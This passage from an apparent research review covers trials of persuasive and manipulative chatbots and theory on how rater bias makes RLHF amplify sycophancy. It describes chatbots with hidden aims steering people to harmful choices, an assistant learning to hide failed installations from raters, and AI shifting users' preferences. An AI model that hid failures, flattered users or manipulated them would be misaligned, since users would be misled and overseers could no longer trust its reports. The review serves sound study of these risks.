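Trials of persuasive chatbots provide an independent check on the models. Researchers typically give a chatbot a persuasive aim, let people talk to it and measure how much it persuades them. Few of these trials fit a learning model to participants' data, but several are large enough to compare topics and techniques, and some record which people were persuaded most.

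### How far a conversation moves people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of persuasive chatbots, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated it again. The trial covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further toward the chatbot's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

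The simulations of an agreeing chatbot assume that beliefs move much faster than they did in the trials. In the simulations, a single favourable report takes a naive user from 50% to 60%. If agreement ratings are read as probabilities, which is a loose comparison, a whole conversation with an average of 5.6 factual claims did about as much as one simulated report. Each claim would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, compared with 1.5 for a simulated report. An undecided user would need 68 claims on one side, and none on the other, to become 99% sure. The simulations also leave out forgetting, since a Bayesian keeps a belief until contrary evidence arrives. The fading of the effect over a month could reflect either forgetting or arguments that people met elsewhere.

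People who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved further, by 15.2 points. They had more room to move on the scale, but the result also fits the face-judging experiment by Kovach and colleagues, in which people changed their estimates most when an AI contradicted a firm belief. In the simulation, the sycophantic bot is most dangerous to people who already lean toward a false claim. The trial did not test that prediction, because its chatbots argued for an assigned position whether or not the user shared it.

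Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| A scoring model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
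| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, made more difference to persuasion than model size. Of eight strategies, telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence worked best, while telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim went with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. A Bayesian model predicts roughly this, since more evidence on one side should move people further.

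However, automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated only 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

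The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. One chatbot was no more persuasive when told to make things up than when given the ordinary instruction to use facts. This is a weak test, because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the result fits the model of an agreeing chatbot, in which inventing evidence helps less when there are many true facts to choose from, as there are on most political issues.

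Instructing a model to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and used the same instruction. In their first experiment, it made no clear difference on average. GPT-4.1 was less persuasive with the instruction, raising the share of people who agreed with its position by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 without it. The number of claims therefore predicts persuasion less reliably than the larger trial suggests.

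### What a profile of the user adds

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a chatbot's arguments to its user made them only slightly more persuasive. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none of the three methods they tried added more than one point. The simplest method added the person's initial rating, and their written reasons for it, to the chatbot's instructions. The other two used this information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party, to train either the chatbot or the scoring model. If people differed greatly in which arguments move them, these methods should have given the chatbot a large advantage.

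A simple calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose a chatbot can choose between two arguments that work equally well on average. The difference between their effects varies from person to person along a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the chatbot's prediction of that difference correlates with the truth at r. Choosing the argument that looks better for each person then adds

gain ≈ 0.4 × r × s

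A gain of 0.43 points implies that r × s is about 1.1. If the profiles predicted people's responses perfectly (r = 1), s is only about one point, and even the best model of an individual could add very little. But if they predicted responses poorly (r = 0.1), s is about 11 points, and a perfect model could add more than four points.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first reading, that people respond to different messages in much the same way. Their results are reasonable evidence that knowing the individual adds little, since even people's own reasons for their opinions hardly helped. But the average gain alone cannot rule out the second reading. This kind of profile also differs from a fitted learner model, because it describes who a person is and what they think, but not how far a given piece of evidence moves them or how quickly they lose trust after a mistake.

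All the chatbots in the trial could already respond to whatever the user wrote, so the small gain of 0.43 points measures only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. Personalisation also helps only if different people need different arguments, so the gain does not show how much people differ in how easily they are persuaded. If one person moves 20 points whatever the argument and another moves two, a profile will not improve the choice of argument, but a campaign that could tell these people apart would know whom to approach. Many parameters of learning models describe differences of this kind, such as how much weight someone gives to evidence in general.

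A model of people in general did make chatbots more persuasive. The scoring model estimated how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the listener's opinion, given the conversation so far, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest score. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for open models, but only 0.6 points for models that their developers had already extensively post-trained. Dezfouli and colleagues used a learner model in a similar way to steer players in the choice game.

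A chatbot may persuade people more by reacting to their state from moment to moment than by using a fixed profile. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it received these signals, compared with 12 of 46 when it did not. But in the conversations with signals, the chatbot was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. One or both changes led it to ask fewer questions, so the signals may not have mattered. A better comparison would give the chatbot another person's signals. The trial had only 24 participants, so its result is mainly a reason to run a larger one.

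### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

Trials that measure only whether people changed their opinions count rational persuasion and manipulation together. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as giving people facts and reasons to weigh, and manipulation as getting around their reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. A chatbot can do both in one conversation.

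Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots with hidden aims on 233 people. Participants considered hypothetical financial choices, such as which product to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. One group talked to a neutral assistant, a second to an assistant that secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third to an assistant with the same kind of hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

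In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 28% of cases with the neutral assistant, 61% with the hidden aim and 60% with the added tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 13%, 42% and 42%. Adding the tactics made no detectable difference to these decisions. However, the trial had only about 40 people per group, so it could have missed a modest effect. An assistant with a hidden aim may also use such tactics without being instructed to.

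In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, susceptibility hardly differed between financial and emotional decisions. Compared with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim raised the rate of harmful switches by 33 percentage points in financial scenarios and 30 in emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions because harmful switches were more common there overall, at 49% compared with 32%. But these rates include the neutral group, which also switched more often in financial scenarios. The paper's abstract gives the neutral financial rate as 36% instead of 28%, which would mean people were more susceptible in emotional scenarios.

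Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger comparison of domains with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds or compared two fictional health supplements. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro with instructions to promote one side without deceiving anyone. A second group talked to the same model with instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A third group read cards with arguments that also favoured one side. The table shows how many of the people initially opposed to the promoted option changed sides, and how many of all participants committed some of their bonus money afterwards.

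| Domain and outcome | Cards | Chatbot with an aim | Chatbot with an aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI was least effective on health relative to the baseline cards, a result that Google DeepMind (2026) highlighted in its summary. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. With tactics, the chatbot got more people to change sides on health than on policy. The model's safety training may also have made it less persuasive on health, since participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. The ranking of domains therefore depends on the baseline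 and the chatbot as well as on how open people are to influence.

The comparison between countries has a similar problem, because it pooled people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most outcomes, which shows that people in these countries changed their minds and spent money at different rates. To show that people in one country are more susceptible to AI, the researchers would have to compare the chatbot's advantage over the cards between countries.

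The tactics again added little in most cases. In the policy conversations, the chatbot used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when instructed to and in 9% otherwise, yet the two versions were about equally effective. People tended to move less toward the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to fear or guilt when people were already resisting. The main exception was health, where the tactics raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%.

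These results broadly fit the belief-updating models, which have terms for the strength of the evidence and trust in its source but not for guilt or urgency. They also mean that counting manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies does not reliably measure its influence. A regulator would learn more by finding out whether the chatbot has a hidden aim.

### Opinions and actions

The same table shows much larger effects on opinions than on giving or spending money. The share of people who changed sides was 15 to 18 percentage points higher with the policy conversations than with the cards. The share who gave money was only two to three points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Spending on health supplements did not change significantly either.

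Finance was the only area where the chatbot significantly increased the number of people who put money at stake. But these people invested in their own chosen mix of funds, which was not necessarily the mix the chatbot favoured. The chatbot may have made some of them more confident in their own plan without moving them closer to that mix.

Under the learning models, we would expect a gap between opinions and actions, because low choice sensitivity or a strong habit can keep a new expectation from changing a choice. Money may also contribute to the gap, since giving away part of a bonus costs participants money and changing a rating does not. None of these trials estimated choice sensitivity, so they cannot show which explanation is right, but they do show that predictions about choices need to be tested on choices with real consequences. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only stated opinions,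 and the choices in the trial by Sabour and colleagues had no consequences.

### Which people moved more

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that predict how much a chatbot influences someone. In their Talk2AI trial, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with a chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their views. People reported more change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable and extraverted, or scored higher on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking.

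Of these traits, trust fits the models best. Greater trust corresponds to a higher starting value for the adviser or a greater weight on advice in the adviser models, and to a higher likelihood ratio in Bayesian models. An effect of need for cognition makes sense if chatbots persuade mainly through information, because people who enjoy thinking may engage more with the arguments. The learning models have no obvious counterpart to agreeableness or extraversion.

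However, Talk2AI measured whether people felt they had changed, and their conviction in their original arguments stayed largely stable over the four weeks. Agreeable people may simply be more willing to tell researchers that a conversation affected them. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the title's claim that chatbots can persuade only susceptible people goes further than the evidence. When Carrillo and colleagues asked participants to divide an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity, the same kinds of information predicted the answers less well than they predicted reported opinion change.

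The statistics suggest that people differ in lasting ways. In one analysis, everything the researchers had measured explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change, and stable differences between people that these measures did not capture explained another 38%. Some of that 38% may reflect a habit of giving high or low ratings, but some may also come from a trait that questionnaires miss and a learner model might detect. To test this, researchers would have to fit a model to each person's earlier choices or judgements and see whether it predicts later opinion change better than the questionnaire does.

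Other studies give the traits only mixed support. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial switches (p = 0.03), and those who trusted AI more showed a similar but non-significant tendency (p = 0.09). Biswas and colleagues found no such link for trust in automation or enjoyment of thinking, but they measured updating from feedback, which may have little to do with feeling persuaded by a conversation.

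Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When LLMs Manipulate* that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed characteristic of a person, because it varied with wording and context in their study. They gave 120 people twelve tasks with either neutral or manipulative AI responses and combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.22 for neutral responses, 0.46 for appeals to the common good and 0.58 for appeals to authority, the most effective tactic. Some of the effect remained a week later.

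Susceptibility could still be a trait despite that variation, since the same people could be the most susceptible to every tactic. Each participant faced several tactics, so researchers could check this using individual results, but not using the averages for each tactic. Some of the paper's figures may also be unreliable, since it gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the score as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

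Asif and colleagues compared manipulative responses with neutral ones, while the two trials in which tactics added little also included a chatbot that had an aim but no instructions to use tactics. This difference may explain why Asif and colleagues found a large effect of wording. Much of a tactic's apparent effect may come from the AI pushing people in one direction, with or without tactics.

A meta-analysis also suggests that context matters, though it cannot show whether individuals differ. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 people in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference was almost zero (0.02 standard deviations), but about 76% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would explain. Each result averages over many people,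 so the results could vary just as much if everyone within each experiment responded identically.

Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the topic and whether the exchange was interactive together explained most of the differences between experiments, although none did so alone. But with only 12 results, a combination of factors can fit well by chance. The trial by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence that the model matters. An earlier experiment found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign advertisements, but in this trial, which used newer models, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points and an advertisement raised it by 14. However, the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns, so part of the chatbots' advantage may have come from having more time to persuade people.

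## How raters' biases enter a reward model and grow in training

In most persuasion trials, researchers told the chatbot which position to promote. But a chatbot can also influence people in a direction nobody chose, because during training it can pick up the biases of the people who rate its responses. The size of this effect depends on how a reward model turns raters' choices into scores and how strongly training then favors high scores.

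### A theory of how raters choose

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that a rater values each response by some amount, perceives those values with random error and picks the response that seems better. The choice probability follows the softmax rule, so a developer who knows the probability P that raters choose response A over response B can work backwards to the difference in scores:

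r_A − r_B = log(P / (1 − P))

If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A's score is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. The scores must also be consistent across pairs, so if raters choose B over C 60% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 69% of the time.

Random errors do limited harm. A rater who sometimes clicks without reading moves the percentages toward 50%, which shrinks the differences between scores but does not reverse them. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) extends the model by estimating how often each rater chooses at random, so developers can account for careless raters.

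A steady bias does more damage because the standard model has no term for it. Suppose raters value an accurate correction 0.3 more than an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, but their bias toward agreement adds 0.7 to the agreeing answer. They then choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.4 higher than the correction. Collecting more comparisons makes the 0.4 estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to what raters value.

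Estimating each rater's quality does not correct a bias that they all share. A rater who resisted it would disagree with the others and might look careless. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of evaluators who favour men when comparing job candidates. Under the standard model, their choices would count as evidence that the men were better. Shared biases can also come from the conditions in which raters work, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

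### How training enlarges a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such scores makes a model more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They measure raters' bias on mixed pairs, which contain one response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

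P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model describes raters correctly, B equals the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of corrections. If the model is only approximately right, agreeing responses still score higher on average when B is positive and large enough compared with the model's error.

Training then adjusts the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from the starting model. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, it maximises

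average reward − (1/λ) × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how much the two distributions over responses differ, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(λr), where r is its score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues proved that the share of agreeing responses changes by

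change = Cov(A, exp(λr)) / average of exp(λr)

where A is 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The covariance and the average both refer to the starting model's responses. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher exp(λr) on average than corrections.

If raters prefer agreement 60% to 40% in every mixed pair, each agreeing response scores 0.41 more than each correction. Since exp(0.41) is about 1.5, every unit of λ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that starts out agreeing with mistaken users 40% of the time has starting odds of 2 to 3. At λ = 1 the odds are even, so the model agrees 50% of the time. At λ = 5 they are 2/3 × 1.5⁵ = 5.1, so it agrees 84% of the time, far more often than the 60% at which raters chose agreement.

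Developers can also apply pressure without further training, by having the model write N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues proved that

change = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the response in question. The scores enter this formula only through their rank. In the example, every agreeing response outranks every correction, so the best of four agrees unless all four are corrections. The probability of agreement is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%, however small the gap in scores. The table compares the two methods for a clear bias and a very slight one.

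| | Raters prefer agreement 60% to 40% | Raters prefer agreement 51% to 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 40% |
| Training, λ = 1 | 50% | 41% |
| Training, λ = 5 | 84% | 45% |
| Training, λ = 10 | 97% | 50% |
| Best of four | 87% | 87% |

The last row is an extreme case because the example has only two scores. In practice, responses of each kind vary in clarity, length and other qualities, and the two kinds' scores overlap. If scores within each kind vary widely compared with the gap between the kinds, a slight bias changes best-of-N selection only slightly.

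Shapira and colleagues also point out that if the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. If the model in the example began by agreeing 1% of the time, it would agree 7% of the time at λ = 5. This is still a sevenfold increase, but a much smaller change in percentage points than in the original example.

### When averages mislead

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that scores agreement lower than correction on average, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09.

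For a model that starts at 40% agreement, training reduces agreement only up to about λ = 0.1. By λ = 1, agreement has risen to 47%, because training has nearly eliminated the very bad agreeing responses and made the popular ones more common. A developer who checked only the average scores would miss this increase and conclude that training will reduce agreement.

The reverse can also happen. If every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 2, agreement rises from 40% to 53% at λ = 1 but falls to 25% at λ = 3, because stronger pressure concentrates the policy on the few corrections that score 2. Developers checking a reward model therefore need to consider the highest-scoring responses of each kind as well as the averages, and the pressure they intend to use.

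### How often agreement scores higher

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added pressure from a user to questions from standard tests of factual knowledge. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, they challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. A language model responded to each prompt 64 times when told to support the user and 64 times when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

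Agreeing responses earned a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar results for all three reward models. Corrections scored higher on most prompts. The figure is uncertain because the instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content. A reward model's preference for an encouraging tone would raise the scores of some agreeing responses. At least one question, about the model's favourite colour, was not factual.

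Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to responses from another model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and decreased on the others. This supports the theory, but the test was easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. The result mainly shows that a score gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's.

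### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

penalty = (1/λ) × log(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(λr) over agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over corrections. If the result is negative, no penalty is necessary. In the worked example it is 0.41, the whole gap in scores, and agreement stays at 40%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the model learns from raters, but it does not remove sycophancy that was there before training.

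They did not train a model with this penalty. To use it, a developer must know which of a user's beliefs are false and be able to detect agreement reliably. The model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through what it leaves out.

Developers could also try to collect less biased comparisons by using independent raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate responses to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Independent raters would share the prompt writer's misconception less often, but they might still favour agreement because it seems kind. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their conjecture.

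### Why the bias cannot simply be subtracted

The penalty works only where someone already knows that agreement is a mistake. Otherwise, developers would have to infer the bias from raters' choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone does not contain enough information to do this. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

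The raters in the worked example show the problem. All of these explanations predict that they will choose agreement 60% of the time:

| What raters value more | Bias in their choices |
|---|---|
| Agreement, by 0.41 | None |
| Neither | 0.41 toward agreement |
| Correction, by 1.00 | 1.41 toward agreement |
| Agreement, by 1.00 | 0.59 toward correction |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when several explanations fit a person's behavior equally well, choosing the simplest does not reveal what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do, so they never make mistakes. Even a sensible account of someone's wants has an alternative of about the same length, in which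 the person wants the opposite and always plans badly. Part of the argument is informal, because nobody has a precise definition of a sensible account.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need normative assumptions, meaning judgements about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. Such an assumption is easy to defend for factual questions, because raters who prefer a false answer to a true one have probably made an error. It is harder to defend when a grieving user asks for advice and raters prefer the more comforting reply. Developers could hide the user's opinion from some raters and measure how much seeing it changes raters' choices. But this experiment would not show whether the change was a bias or a reasonable response to what the user needed.

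Some proposals make these assumptions inside the training method. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) estimates how rational a rater is likely to be on each comparison and weights the comparison accordingly, which requires an outside standard of rationality. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that people can form preferences while being asked about them, so there may be no settled preference to recover. A more accurate learner model would not remove the difficulty either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

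### Raters who want different things

A reward model learns from many people but usually gives each response a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information.

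Suppose a response could include a piece of information that 80% of users find a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, and the other 20% value at +10. Including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per user on average. But a comparison records only which response a rater prefers, not how much it matters to them. Since 80% of raters choose the response without the information, the reward model scores that response log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher.

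Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score that here equals a response's average probability of beating the others. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. For example, the low-income students would make exactly the same choices if they valued the information at only +0.1. Bradley–Terry learning does recover the ranking by average value when differences between raters act like random noise that affects every response in the same way.

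The same problem could hide the harm from sycophancy. If most users mildly enjoy agreement and a few are at risk of a delusional spiral, their comparisons will favour agreement even when the harm to those few outweighs everyone else's enjoyment.

To detect such disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores. They used a dataset in which some raters had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of their method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure showed that raters had applied different standards, even though the model had not been given this information.

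The range of scores also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. Another version of the new method preferred it for 13% when Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each response by the low end of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. But this approach depends on raters disagreeing, so if they all prefer answers that agree with them, it would probably miss that bias.

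### Raters who see only part of what the AI did

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour without any bias in what they value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message. A log without an error could then mean the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program.

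Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −10 and no attempt 0. A rater who thinks a clean log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, and otherwise means no attempt was made, values it at −1 and prefers it to a log that shows an error. Training therefore favours hiding errors, although a hidden failure is the worst outcome. The log that shows the error would score higher only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%.

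Lang and colleagues proved that in settings like this, ordinary RLHF produces the policy that looks best to raters. When this policy is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the results more than they would under the best policy. In overjustification, the AI gives up some real value to keep the rater from underestimating its results. For example, an assistant might fill the log with unnecessary detail to prove that an installation worked. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, but it does not assume that the AI intends to deceive anyone.

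Developers could try to correct the scores by modelling raters' beliefs about what they cannot see. In two simulated installation tasks, each with two settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that used the rater's exact beliefs found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that case did not contain enough information to identify the best policy. If two outcomes always look the same to the rater, developers can learn only an average of their values from comparisons, even when they know exactly what the rater believes.

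Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position. They see the facts the chatbot reported but not those it left out, so their ratings cannot reliably penalise the kind of selective reporting that misled simulated users in the conversation models.

### Preferences that the AI can change

All these methods treat raters' preferences as fixed, but a response can change the preferences of the person who judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, so he rates each later one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets the highest total by converting him, provided the interaction lasts at least three steps.

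Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if he was already a believer when training began, this rule would keep him one even if he later had doubts. Using his final preferences is worse, because the system can then ignore his original objections. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF for language models resembles this last rule, since raters judge a response after reading it. A response can score well by persuading the rater that it is good, whether with sound reasons or flattery. The comparison is loose, because a paid rater who reads one exchange has much less time to change than a user who talks to a chatbot for months.

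Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some, but not all, of the incentive to influence people. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because it counts the −100 for the first conspiracy theory and none of the later gains. But it may choose clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later. A system with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account.

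Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. Each rule either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the AI could do very little. One of the cautious rules permits influence only if every version of the person would consider the outcome at least as good as having no AI, which in Bob's case leaves the system nothing to do.

Influence can be defined by comparison with what would have happened without the AI, and susceptibility needs a similar baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. It notes that the right baseline depends on the setting, and for an educational assistant it could be the influence of a human tutor. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population whose values are changing.

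### When a better model of raters helps

In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people choose rationally apart from some noise harmed estimates of what they wanted much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small prize nearby because they have not noticed a larger one further away. An observer who makes the standard assumption would conclude that the person does not care much about the larger prize, while an observer who knows how far ahead the person looks would avoid this mistake.

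Nobody has a perfect model of human choice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in principle, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed model is almost identical to the person's real behaviour. The cases constructed to show this are artificial, because the small errors fall on exactly the actions that the observer happened to see.

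Under a further condition, the error stays under control. Roughly, someone who becomes less likely to choose an action as a reward increases must not become more likely to choose it again as the reward increases further. Hong and colleagues then proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on what the person wants. Halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the error in the reward.

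They tested this with simulated people who had false beliefs or were short-sighted, and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to how people played, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. These experiments used demonstrations of a task, so they are only indirect evidence about raters who compare written answers.

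The proof also assumes that an observer with a correct model of the person could infer a single reward from the behaviour. It does not provide a way to find such a model, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that no one can identify the correct model from behaviour alone. Lang and colleagues likewise proved that small errors about raters' beliefs do little harm, but only when the comparisons leave no ambiguity. Better models of raters are therefore most useful after someone has decided what counts as a mistake and made sure raters can see what matters.

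The effect of a small error also depends on how the developer uses the scores. In the worked example, suppose the developer estimates the raters' bias toward agreement at 0.35 instead of 0.41 and subtracts it. Training at λ = 5 then raises agreement from 40% to only 47%, compared with 84% without the correction. But best-of-four selection still picks an agreeing response 87% of the time, because agreeing responses still score slightly higher. If the developer subtracts 0.45 instead, agreement falls to 35% with training and to 3% with best-of-four selection.

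## What preference data, training runs and deployed assistants show

In theory, training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree in the model. Whether this happens in practice depends first on how strongly real raters prefer agreement.

### Agreement in preference data

The first evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from one of Anthropic's public datasets by 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model given these labels predicted which response the rater had picked 71% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being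 picked by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

A preference for agreement is not always a bias, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in an audit of three datasets at Meta. An automated grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, assessed whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

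| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference for mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowd-workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

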